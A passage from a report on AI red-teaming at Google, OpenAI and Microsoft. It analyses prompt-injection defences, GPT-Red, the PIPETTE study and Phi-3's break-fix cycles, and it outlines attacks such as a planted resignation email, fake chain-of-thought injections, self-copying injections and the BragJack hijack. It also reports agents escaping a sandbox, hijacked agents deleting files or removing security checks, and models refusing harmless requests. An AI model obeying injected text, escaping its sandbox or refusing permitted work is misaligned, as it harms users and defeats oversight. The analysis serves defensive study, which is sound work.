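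The paper's lesson is that training alone is insufficient. In a white paper on AI agents, Google argues for combining it with other controls because attackers can still manipulate the model's judgement, while traditional software restrictions aren't sensitive to context and may block too much useful work. David C would put more weight on the restrictions. The disagreement is mostly about how much usefulness a company will give up, and a company that sells an assistant has an interest in giving up little.

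By 2026 the testing had spread well beyond the research team. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes a permanent cycle for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office products. New attacks come from four sources:

- human red teams, which attack the products using realistic user profiles
- automated red-teaming, which generates attacks and revises them
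- outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws and sometimes try features before release
- attacks that other people have already published

Google's staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is a duplicate, classify it by technique and effect, and then assign it to someone responsible for fixing it. A system called Simula generates variations on the attack, which the company splits into one set for retraining its defences and another for checking them. Finally, the team measures what a defence contributes by running simulated attacks on the products with the defence on and off.

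Staff can quickly change a software rule through a central configuration, for example to block a suspicious pattern of text or to stop the agent from using certain tools one after another. Retraining a filter or Gemini itself takes longer. A quick rule may catch only the exact attack that prompted it, but it gives the company some protection during the slower work. A company that tested once a year would have little use for such quick repairs, because it would rarely have a new attack to block.

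Gavish says that training has made Gemini significantly better at disregarding injected instructions, but gives no attack success rates. The final measurement uses variations on known attacks, which make a good regression test, and holding some back prevents a filter from passing by memorising its training examples. But because Google has already catalogued the attacks they are based on, evidence about adaptive attackers has to come from the red teams and outside researchers.

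### Agents in the Chrome browser

A browser agent is harder to protect than an email assistant. It reads pages from all over the web, any of which may contain hostile text in an advertisement or a product review, and it can act on sites where the user is already logged in. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains how Google planned to contain such an agent.

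The model that plans the agent's actions reads web pages, and Google accepts that hostile pages can influence it. Chrome uses Spotlighting to steer that model towards the user's instructions, even though Google DeepMind's tests had shown how far Spotlighting weakens under adaptive attack. Chrome also uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to review each proposed action and reject any that don't serve the user's goal. The critic sees a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly.

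Parker says that CaMeL partly inspired this design, but Chrome's version is looser. CaMeL writes its program before it reads any untrusted text, while Chrome's planner reads the page before choosing an action, so the critic has to catch any bad choice afterwards. An attacker could try to make the planner propose an action whose description sounds reasonable, such as an extra step needed to finish a purchase. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks presented in this way often worked. However, CaMeL's stricter order would work poorly for browsing, because an agent often has to see the page before it can choose what to click.

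Chrome also restricts which websites the agent can use during a task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type, so a compromised agent can't carry data to an unrelated site. The first release used only the second list. Ordinary software checks also make the agent ask before it opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and before it signs in with a saved password. Parker makes a weaker promise about purchases and messages, writing only that the agent "will try to pause" for permission.

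To test these layers together, Google built software that creates malicious websites in an isolated environment and sends the agent to them. Security researchers write the first attacks, and language models expand on them. The team prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, such as those in advertisements or social media posts, and those that could do lasting harm, such as stealing passwords or money. Engineers see the attack success rate after each change, so they can catch one that weakens security before it spreads. Chrome's automatic updates then deliver fixes quickly.

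This comes closer to testing a deployment than the original Gemini suite did, because an attack has to get past the critic and the site restrictions as well as the model. The priorities are sensible for a browser with billions of users, but Google may take longer to address an unusual attack on a small group of people. Google published no success rates for Chrome either, so outsiders can judge the design but not how well it works.

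### What outsiders found

Other researchers have attacked the finished products. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* recounts two studies by the security company SafeBreach. The hostile text arrived in a Google Calendar invitation in one study and could arrive in a message from almost any messaging app in the other. Both attacks got Gemini to do things the user had not authorised, and they combined techniques to get past several layers of filters. These demonstrations don't measure how often such attacks would work, but they show that the bare model's weakness still matters after Google adds its safeguards.

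Browser agents can also fail in ways that tests with hostile web pages would miss. In September 2026, security researcher Gal Weizman disclosed BragJack, an attack that uses a malicious browser extension. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists Chrome, Microsoft Edge and three other products among those affected. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that the extension intercepts the browser's traffic and gives the agent its own complete set of instructions. It could then make the agent read local files or send a summary of the user's emails to an outside party.

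In the formula above, the attacker controls only the planted text, t, but BragJack also gives the attacker control of the user's request, u. A model that resists every hostile email in Google DeepMind's suite could still follow BragJack's instructions, because they arrive through a trusted channel. The victim must already have installed the extension, which makes the attack harder to carry out than sending an email. Google and Microsoft have issued patches, and the research earned more than $20,000 in rewards. Finding the flaw took conventional knowledge of browser security, which is a good reason to keep browser security specialists on a team that also runs automated attacks on the model.

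New features create more routes of this kind. WebMCP lets websites offer tools directly to browser agents, and Chrome warns in its guidance that attackers can manipulate agents through the tools those agents trust (Montti, 2026, *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*). A test suite built around email and calendar entries needs new scenarios to cover such tools, however often it runs the old ones.

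Google's newest models seem much harder to attack. The security company PromptArmor advertises *FrontierBreach*, its test of agents doing long office tasks, as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to make its attacks sound exceptional, but if the claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon is still open to attack despite a perfect score on every other known benchmark.

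## OpenAI's trained attackers, from the Atlas browser to GPT-Red

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, ChatGPT reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, so it can encounter the same kinds of hostile pages as Google's agent in Chrome. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains a security update that the company released after its automated red-teaming found a new class of prompt injection. OpenAI trained a language model to carry out the attacks, whereas Google DeepMind's suite uses four set methods to search for hostile texts. By July 2026, OpenAI had developed its approach into a much stronger system called GPT-Red.

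### An attacker that can rehearse

OpenAI trained the Atlas attacker by reinforcement learning, as Nasr and colleagues did for some attacks in the October study. The main addition is a simulator that predicts how the browser agent would behave if it came across a given injection. While the attacker is still working out what to write, it can send a draft to the simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises and retests the draft, several times if necessary, before producing a final version.

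This record is much more useful than a verdict of success or failure. If a planted email fails, the agent may never have opened it, or may have read it and decided that the user wouldn't want the requested action. The attacker needs to know which happened because each calls for a different revision. Google's Actor Critic method gives its attacker a probability, which shows how close an attempt came to succeeding but not why it failed.

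Outside attackers don't get this record, because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning. The company hopes this access will help it find attacks before anyone else does. Outsiders might never have found some of these attacks, so a success can overstate the immediate danger. But if an attacker with this access fails, that is better evidence of safety than a failure by one who could see less.

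Reinforcement learning suits this work because a realistic attack can take many steps, and the attacker may learn only at the end whether it succeeded. OpenAI writes that most earlier automated red-teaming found simple failures, such as an agent printing a set phrase or making one wrong tool call. Its own attacker could lead an agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI also built the attacker from its most advanced models, so it should improve as they do. This seems to matter a good deal, since Kurakin and colleagues found that stronger attacking models beat an unchanged defender more often.

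The method depends on how closely the simulator resembles the real agent. If the two behave differently, the attacker may learn tricks that work only in simulation and miss others that would work on the real agent. OpenAI doesn't report how often the simulated attacks also succeeded in the real browser.

### From a planted email to a new release

In OpenAI's example, the attacker places an email in a user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on that, the agent comes across the email, treats its instructions as genuine and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

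The original Gemini suite could have missed this failure because it counts only leaks of private information, and a resignation letter needn't contain any. A request for confirmation might have prevented the failure. OpenAI tells Atlas users that it designs its agents to ask before certain actions, including sending an email, but it doesn't say whether the agent asked in this case.

When the attacker finds new attacks, OpenAI updates the agent through adversarial training, concentrating on the attacks that beat the current version. Staff also study the records of successful attacks for weaknesses outside the model, such as in monitoring or in the safety instructions that OpenAI adds to the agent's prompt. The December update included a newly trained model, which went to all Atlas users, and stronger safeguards around it. The same loop can start from an attack that criminals are already using,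 once OpenAI has seen and reproduced it.

OpenAI didn't publish attack success rates for the agent from before or after the update, the number of attacks found, or how long the repairs took. So readers can tell that the loop produced an update, but not how much it improved safety. The company says its attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports, but it doesn't say whether people found any that the attacker missed.

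OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites when the task allows, and to give it specific instructions instead of telling it to read the mail and do whatever is needed. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that experts see the risks as "a feature not a bug", which fits David C's account.

### Training the attacker and the defenders together

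Automated attackers tend to repeat themselves, as DeepMind's did in 2022 with its questions about invisibility. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says such attackers often reuse known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this by first generating varied goals and then training an attacker to pursue them.

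OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which opponents improve by competing with each other. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that the attacker and a varied group of defending models learned at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a genuine failure, such as a successful injection. A defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it gained nothing by refusing everything. Once the defenders had learned to resist a trick, GPT-Red no longer earned a reward for it and had to find another.

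Each training scenario specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counted as success. Without limits on its control, GPT-Red could succeed by rewriting the user's request, which a stranger sending an email can't do.

By the end of its training, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. The company then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. Weaker predecessors had supplied attacks for each production model since GPT-5.3.

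### Tests against people and working systems

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on its own copy of a 2025 public test of indirect prompt injection. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%.

That is a very large gap, whereas in the October study the crowd beat the automated search. The size of the human team may explain part of the difference, but OpenAI doesn't state how many people took part in its comparison or how many attempts each side had. GPT-Red had also practised very extensively on language models, perhaps including close relatives of GPT-5.1.

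It would help to know how much the successes overlap. If GPT-Red broke every scenario that the human testers broke, the testers added nothing on this test. If there was no overlap, the testers' 13% would cover most of the 16% that GPT-Red missed, and a company that dropped them would lose that coverage.

GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine in OpenAI's office that was run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. It received a description of the system and access to a close simulation, where it could watch the agent's tool calls and refine its attacks. It then used them on the real machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The result comes from only one machine, but it shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a live system.

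In a third test, the target was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. Across ten scenarios, GPT-Red got the agent to leak sensitive data more often, and with less text, than GPT-5.5 did when simply instructed to attack. GPT-Red's special training therefore seems to make it a better attacker than general ability alone would, although ten scenarios is a small sample.

### What the training did for GPT-5.6

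An early version of GPT-Red discovered what OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought attacks, in which the hostile text imitates the model's private reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that the team had never seen this class of attack before. The attacks' success rate reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1 but was below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 for which OpenAI gives results. On the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the best production model of four months earlier.

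The most striking figure that OpenAI gives is 0.05%: only about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct injections still beats GPT-5.6 Sol. It would be a mistake to set this beside the 84% against GPT-5.1. The 84% counts scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful attack, while the 0.05% appears to count individual attempts. An attacker who can keep trying cares about the chance of at least one success. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

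1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.05%, at least one of a thousand independent attempts would succeed about 39% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and GPT-5.6 Sol may be unbreakable in most scenarios and weak in a few. OpenAI would need to publish the share of scenarios with at least one success to show whether this is the case.

The term "direct" is also unclear. It usually means that the attacker talks to the model, as in a jailbreak, but OpenAI's sample of a fake-reasoning attack arrives inside a file that the agent finds through a search. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several of its indirect injection tests covering developer tools and browsing, and it now considers those tests too easy to be useful.

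In the October study, the attackers came after the defences and could study them, whereas GPT-Red finished its training before GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks. GPT-Red could still revise its texts in response to GPT-5.6, but it had no chance to learn from a long series of attempts against it. The 0.05% is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol resists this attacker, but weaker evidence about the next one, since Gemini 4 Argon also looked perfect until a stronger model attacked it.

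A model can also seem robust because it refuses more or does less. OpenAI checked for this by testing general ability and unnecessary refusals, and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected.

### Why OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself

OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red, because anyone who had it could use it to hijack other companies' agents. The vending machine case supports withholding it, since GPT-Red manipulated another company's agent using only a description and a simulation. Keeping GPT-Red separate from the models OpenAI sells also lets those models learn from its attacks without being trained to attack.

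*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over about four and a half days. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face called the attack "different from anything we had handled before". Testing strong agents therefore carries risks, even for people outside the test.

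### Injections that copy themselves

In June 2026, while training GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave a GPT-Red-type attacker an additional goal. The injection had to make the agent both carry out a harmful task and repeat the injection where others could read it. OpenAI disclosed the results on 25 September and compared them to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next.

In the simplest case, an agent replying to an email included the hostile text in its reply, where the recipient's agent might read it. Cross also describes an agent that deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file, and another that removed a security check from a piece of software. All of this happened in simulation, and OpenAI saw no sign of such attacks in real use.

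In the published examples, one agent copies the text, but no chain of agents passes it on. A worm keeps spreading only if each affected agent passes it to more than one other on average. If an agent sends the text to k other agents, and each obeys and forwards it with probability q, then k × q must be greater than 1. An agent that writes to 20 others would need more than one in 20 of them to obey. Nobody has published a measurement of q for the mix of models and filters that a real message would meet, so it is still unclear whether the text would spread.

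OpenAI now uses self-copying as one of the goals in GPT-Red's training, and expects future models to resist it better. Commentators whom Cross cites would also restrict which agents can send messages or change files. That seems wise, because requiring approval for outgoing mail can stop the attack from spreading even if no model recognises it.

The discovery also shows that an automated programme still needs people to choose its goals. GPT-Red looks for texts that achieve a goal, but OpenAI's staff thought to ask whether an injection could reproduce. An attacker rewarded only for stealing data would have received no extra reward for finding one that did.

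### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

A loop that trains on its own discoveries needs those discoveries to be varied. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 20 November 2026) describes an experiment in which the tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence. The experiment comes from *PIPETTE*, a 2026 paper by He, Wang and colleagues at universities in Canada, China and Sweden.

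The researchers compared two automated attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and *PISmith*, the tool that had already beaten Meta-SecAlign. Each attacked two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every attack that worked. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

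The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the agent to copy what it had done on the same task without an injection. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for finishing the task without obeying the attacker. They then tested the trained agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three unfamiliar attacks: a fixed one, TAP, and the search method from the October study. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best. Its last column covers the researchers' own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

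| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Agents trained on PISmith's larger collection were easier to hijack than agents trained on RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons. This doesn't mean they were easier to hijack than untrained agents. PIPETTE-Red gathered the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and gave the best defence every time, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself.

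The evidence against PISmith's collection is also weaker than the headline suggests. The 27.5% and 47.5% figures represent 11 and 19 of the 40 tasks, and if the two collections were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The other three comparisons differ by only one or two tasks, and on Llama-8B the collections were almost the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 attacks. Zorz adds that the researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B on them, so the percentages describe known weak spots rather than ordinary use.

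The proposed explanation is more persuasive than those percentages alone. Both tools attack a model that never changes, so a trick that works once keeps earning rewards. Both also try to encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's attacker had satisfied that measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

He and colleagues looked for the repetition directly. They had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a list of basic techniques. They then scored how well the growing list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising early in the run. PIPETTE-Red reached about 0.60.

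PIPETTE-Red does better because it receives an extra reward for new techniques:

reward = S × (1 − E)

S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and E is the extent to which techniques already on the list explain it. A reworded copy of an old attack has an E close to 1, so it earns almost no reward even if it works. Nonsense earns no reward because it fails, even if it looks new. The researchers update the list throughout the run and keep the old techniques on it, so the attacker cannot return to an earlier trick and collect the reward again.

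Even so, the researchers don't claim that repetition is the only cause of the weaker defences. PIPETTE-Red's collections were larger as well as more varied, and nobody has checked the language model's scores against human judgement.

In the experiment, training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks also made Llama-8B worse at ordinary tasks. It completed between 15% and 30% of them, down from 40%, a loss that OpenAI says GPT-5.6 avoided. Agents may learn to stop work whenever a document looks suspicious, which blocks the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished. The researchers' full method, which also trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request, avoided this loss. Repeated attacks then succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time on three models. One was GPT-OSS-20B, a model OpenAI lets anyone download, on which the stronger of two searches had previously succeeded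 92.5% of the time. The attackers were small models with about 250 attempts per task, so a stronger attacker would probably do better.

### Does self-play avoid the same trap?

GPT-Red's defenders learned during training, while RL-Hammer's and PISmith's did not, and this seems to be the most important difference between them. GPT-Red got no reward for a trick that every defender resisted, so its training encouraged it to try new ones in a way that the other two's did not. Still, at least one predecessor did find something new, fake-reasoning attacks.

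Self-play doesn't guarantee variety, though. If the defenders learn to recognise particular wordings, the attacker can succeed by rewording the same trick. If they forget an old attack while learning to resist a new one, the attacker can alternate between the two. OpenAI could test for both problems by counting distinct techniques, as *PIPETTE* does, but it has published no such count. Without one, the number of attacks GPT-Red produces is a poor guide to its coverage.

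More seriously, the attacker and its targets may share blind spots. OpenAI builds GPT-Red, the defending models and the scenarios used for both, so a type of attack that its staff never imagined can be missing from all three. BragJack, for example, took over the user's request through a browser extension, and an attacker confined to emails and web pages would not have found it.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation and limited with attacks that use images. Models trained on its output will get little practice against either. One of the self-copying attacks led an agent through a series of messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that this attack was found by GPT-5.5 running in Codex, not by a GPT-Red model. Adding a second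 attacker that works differently is an inexpensive way to find some of the attacks the first one misses.

### Cost and outside checks

OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red on the scale of some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a huge body of text. OpenAI gives no figure in money or processor time, but few other organisations could afford anything similar. A university could afford the adversarial training that SecPO needed for a small model, though.

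The expense looks more reasonable because OpenAI can reuse a trained attacker against every new model and product, whereas it has to pay human testers each time. But the saving lasts only while the attacker can still find new faults, so a programme of this kind has to keep paying to train better attackers as well as to run them. GPT-5.6 Sol now resists almost all of GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI already plans to train stronger versions of GPT-Red with more computing power.

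Outsiders can check very little of it. They can't run GPT-Red, and OpenAI carried out the comparison with human testers on an internal copy of the public test. Outside researchers can attack GPT-5.6 with their own tools, and OpenAI says it will keep using third-party red-teamers. They may well find faults that GPT-Red missed, but they can't confirm the 84% or 0.05% figures.

The reason for keeping GPT-Red secret applies much less to its results. OpenAI could publish the number of scenarios, the number of attempts allowed in each, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, without helping anyone mount an attack. It could also let an independent tester run GPT-Red under supervision against other companies' models, which would show whether an attacker trained mainly to improve OpenAI's models finds the same weaknesses elsewhere.

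## Microsoft's AI Red Team and its mix of specialists

Google and OpenAI find most of their published attacks with software. Microsoft also automates much of its testing, but it has written more about the people involved. Its AI Red Team is a central group that attacks the company's models and products, usually before customers get them, and its members include security engineers, linguists and a neuroscientist. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They work for Microsoft, as do most of the people who have written about the team, so their account is better evidence of the team's methods than of its effectiveness.

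### From image classifiers to chatbots

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. At first the team attacked older machine learning systems, such as image classifiers, looking for ordinary security holes and for inputs that would fool the systems. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the team's founder, writes in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* that the team's tools, procedures and list of known failures all stopped working when it got early access to GPT-4 in 2022.

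The team also had to reconsider whom it was imitating. It had mostly pictured professional hackers and hostile governments, but a bored teenager with no technical skill can cause trouble with a chatbot, and an ordinary user can get a harmful answer by accident.

Microsoft says its AI Red Team added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist as it began testing for security faults and harmful output together. Siva Kumar later also listed experts in bioweapons and social psychology, and fluent speakers of 17 languages, including Flemish, Mongolian and Telugu.

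By October 2024, the team had completed over 80 operations, or planned rounds of attacks, covering more than 100 products. Some were models on their own, and others were applications built around a model. In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security, but it has since devoted a growing share of its operations to harmful content.

### Describing a fault

A security engineer and a psychologist need a common way to write down what they find. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a scheme with five main parts:

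- the system, meaning the model or product under test
- the actor, the person whom the tester is imitating
- the techniques, the steps that produced the failure
- the weakness that made the failure possible
- the impact, the harm that could follow

In one operation that illustrates the scheme, the system was an application that used generative AI to process videos, and the actor was a hostile user who could upload files to it. The testers scanned the services behind the application and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video component. They prepared a malicious video file, uploaded it and checked the reply for details of internal resources.

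The weakness was server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server inside the company's network to send requests to systems the outsider can't reach directly. It gave an outsider access to internal resources and possibly greater privileges within the system. The remedy was to update the component and run it in isolation, with no network access.

The language model played no part in this failure, so a tester who attacked the application only through conversation, however inventive, would have missed the fault. Recording the weakness separately from the impact also shows the company what to repair. Here the fix was a software update, and retraining the model would not have helped.

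The team plans its operations in the opposite order, starting with the impact. Testers ask what harm a product could do, given its abilities and likely customers, and then work back to how someone might cause it. The same model poses a greater risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with a short story. This approach also saves effort, because a small model that can't decode disguised text, for example, probably doesn't need testing with disguised instructions.

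### Three cases and the expertise they needed

The actor in the scheme doesn't have to be hostile. In two of the team's published cases, the tester imitated someone who meant no harm.

| | Video application | Chatbot | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Hostile user | User in distress | Ordinary user |
| Technique | Uploading a malicious file | Role-play over several turns | Generating 50 images per prompt |
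| Weakness | Outdated component | Poor safety training | Bias in the model |
| Impact | Access to internal resources | Harm to the user's mental health | Reinforced stereotypes |
| Most useful expertise | Computer security | Psychology | Social science |

In the video case, the security engineer knows that old components often have published flaws and knows how to exploit them. The result is easy to check because the server either reveals internal details or it doesn't. Another engineer can repeat the attack and get the same result.

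To test the chatbot, testers posed as users who expressed depressive thoughts or an intention to harm themselves. Siva Kumar argues that this needs people experienced in simulating how real people act in that state. A tester without this experience might announce a crisis in the first message, while a real user might talk about sleep or work for a while before hinting at anything worse.

A psychologist can also judge the replies. A chatbot could harm a desperate user without writing anything a content filter would block, perhaps by agreeing that the situation is hopeless, or by giving a phone number and ending the conversation. Each reply may look acceptable alone while the whole conversation goes badly. This work can also be hard on the testers, as the next section describes.

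Testers used a different method for the image generator. They wrote prompts that described people without giving their gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss, and generated 50 images for each. A single picture of a male boss with a female secretary isn't evidence of bias, because an unbiased generator would sometimes produce the same picture. A generator that drew men and women equally often would usually produce between 18 and 32 female bosses in 50 images, so 20 could easily be chance, but five would be strong evidence of a skew.

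Someone still has to decide what a fair result would be, such as an even split or the actual share of women in the job. Statistics can't settle that choice, but a social scientist can at least explain what each standard would mean for the people in the pictures.

None of this shows that the specialists were necessary. An engineer asked to test for gender bias could also have generated 50 images. Specialists probably contribute most before the test, when someone has to think of the harm, and after it, when someone has to interpret the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't compare their team with one of only engineers. The next section covers studies that have made similar comparisons.

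### Where a model falls short as a judge

A language model can read thousands of replies in the time a psychologist needs to read a few. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that models can recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content, but are less reliable at judging replies about medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A judge in those fields has to know whether an answer is correct, and Ganguli and colleagues doubted that their crowdworkers could tell.

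A judge model can also score consistently while measuring the wrong thing. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says the company's researchers found significant validity gaps in this kind of scoring and in some common red-teaming metrics. A score is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. If a judge gives full marks to a reply to a distressed user because it mentions a helpline, the score may be measuring whether the chatbot follows a rule, and it will rise as developers train the chatbot to mention helplines.

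For faults like gender bias, setting the standard is harder than reading the output. A model could label the people in 50 pictures by gender, although it might make mistakes or repeat the image generator's stereotypes. People would still have to decide what proportion is fair.

Microsoft used expert judgement on a larger scale for its health product, Copilot Health. Over 250 licensed clinicians from more than two dozen countries, along with members of the public, assessed it for clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. The developers also ran targeted red-teaming exercises. Microsoft describes the clinicians' role mainly as reviewing answers, the cheaper alternative to putting doctors on the red team suggested in the first section. Microsoft doesn't say how many faults the clinicians found, or how many of those the automated tests had already caught.

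### What an attack costs

Bullwinkel and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee safety. They cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that if a model has any chance of producing an answer, a long enough prompt will draw it out. Safety training makes that prompt harder to find but doesn't eliminate it.

They therefore borrow a more modest aim from computer security, which is to make an attack cost more than it yields. Suppose an attacker spends F on preparation and c on each attempt, and each attempt has the same independent chance p of success. The attacker will need 1/p attempts on average. If a success is worth V, the attack loses money when

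F + c/p > V

The figures in the next table are invented to show how the inequality behaves.

| Situation | F | c | p | Average cost of a success | V | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | $400 | $2 | 10% | $420 | $1,000 | Yes |
| After a repair | $400 | $2 | 0.2% | $1,400 | $1,000 | No |
| Attack tools get cheaper | $400 | $0.20 | 0.2% | $500 | $1,000 | Yes |
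| Assistant loses some of its access | $400 | $0.20 | 0.2% | $500 | $300 | No |

The repair makes the attack unprofitable, even though it still works once in 500 attempts. The attack then becomes profitable again, with no change to the assistant, because the attacker finds a cheaper way to make each attempt. AI coding assistants that can write attacks on published defences are likely to reduce both F and c. The value of an attack can also rise, for example when a company connects its assistant to a payment system. Changes in prices alone can therefore make a test result out of date, which is a stronger reason for continuous red-teaming than the general point that no system is perfect.

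In the last row, V is lower because the company limits what the assistant can do, as David C recommends. This is often cheaper for a company than reducing p.

Some evidence suggests that attackers care about how much effort a method takes. Siva Kumar says his team searched forums where people trade jailbreaks and found none of the meaningless suffixes that researchers generate by algorithm, whereas handwritten role-play prompts were very common. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that most models were easy to jailbreak at the time, so attackers had no reason to use a harder method. OpenAI's and Google's later results suggest that the best-defended models now take more effort to jailbreak, so attackers may find the harder methods worthwhile.

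Nobody has published real figures, and the argument would have limits even with them. An attacker who reuses one hostile email against thousands of companies spreads the cost of preparing it, so F almost disappears. A teenager who enjoys making a chatbot swear isn't weighing costs against profits, and a government may accept a loss. Raising the cost of attacks doesn't help the user in distress, who isn't an attacker. The economic argument therefore doesn't cover two of the three cases above, and a company that used it to set its whole testing budget would neglect them.

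### Break-fix cycles and the Phi-3 models

A team can raise the cost of attacks through break-fix cycles. Microsoft used them on Phi-3, a family of small language models that it released in April 2024, the smallest of which can run on a phone. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes five stages:

1. The developers collect examples of safe behaviour.
2. They train the model on them.
3. They run benchmarks to select the best versions.
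4. The AI Red Team, working independently of the developers, attacks those versions.
5. The results show which weaknesses remain, and the developers use them to choose examples for the next round.

The red team imitated users who simply asked for harmful content and users who tried simple codes, published jailbreaks and conversations that escalated gradually from harmless questions. Software ran and scored many of the attacks, and people checked the scores and corrected any errors. Neither kind of user was a determined expert, so the tests covered common misuse better than the adaptive search that Nasr and colleagues used.

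After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average when the developers tested them on prompts from the red team. The red team's reports had also guided the training, so this was closer to a regression test than to a new attack. It shows that the developers could fix faults they knew about, but a fresh team would have given a better idea of how many remained undiscovered.

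Other results in the paper are less impressive. In simulated jailbreak conversations scored by GPT-4, the smallest Phi-3 model gave a harmful reply 12.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for Phi-2, an earlier Microsoft model. The two larger Phi-3 models did slightly better, at 10.7% and 11.1%. This small difference doesn't fit Siva Kumar's remark that smaller models are typically safer.

The smallest model also refused many harmless requests. On XSTest, a benchmark of harmful and harmless prompts, it refused 75% of the harmful ones and 23.2% of the harmless ones. Meta's Llama 3 did better on both, refusing 81.5% and 2.4%. The paper gives no XSTest score for Phi-3 from before the break-fix cycles, so the repairs may not have caused the excess refusals. Still, rewarding developers only for blocking attacks will probably lead to more refusals, so every round of a break-fix cycle needs to test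 ordinary usefulness too.

Microsoft extended the work to other languages with Phi-3.5 in August 2024. Fluent speakers of Chinese, Spanish and Dutch translated prompts, tried known jailbreaks and wrote role-play scenarios, some of which drew on their own cultures. The model usually refused direct requests in these languages, but the refusals were often in English. Role-play over several turns still produced hate speech, fake news, and sexual and violent content in every language, including English.

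The fluent speakers found no serious weakness specific to one language. The scenarios written for Dutch and Chinese users produced much the same content when testers tried them in English. This is evidence that adding a specialist does not always uncover new faults. But the test covered only widely used languages, and according to the paper, safety training in English may not carry over as well to less common ones.

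### Putting attackers and defenders together

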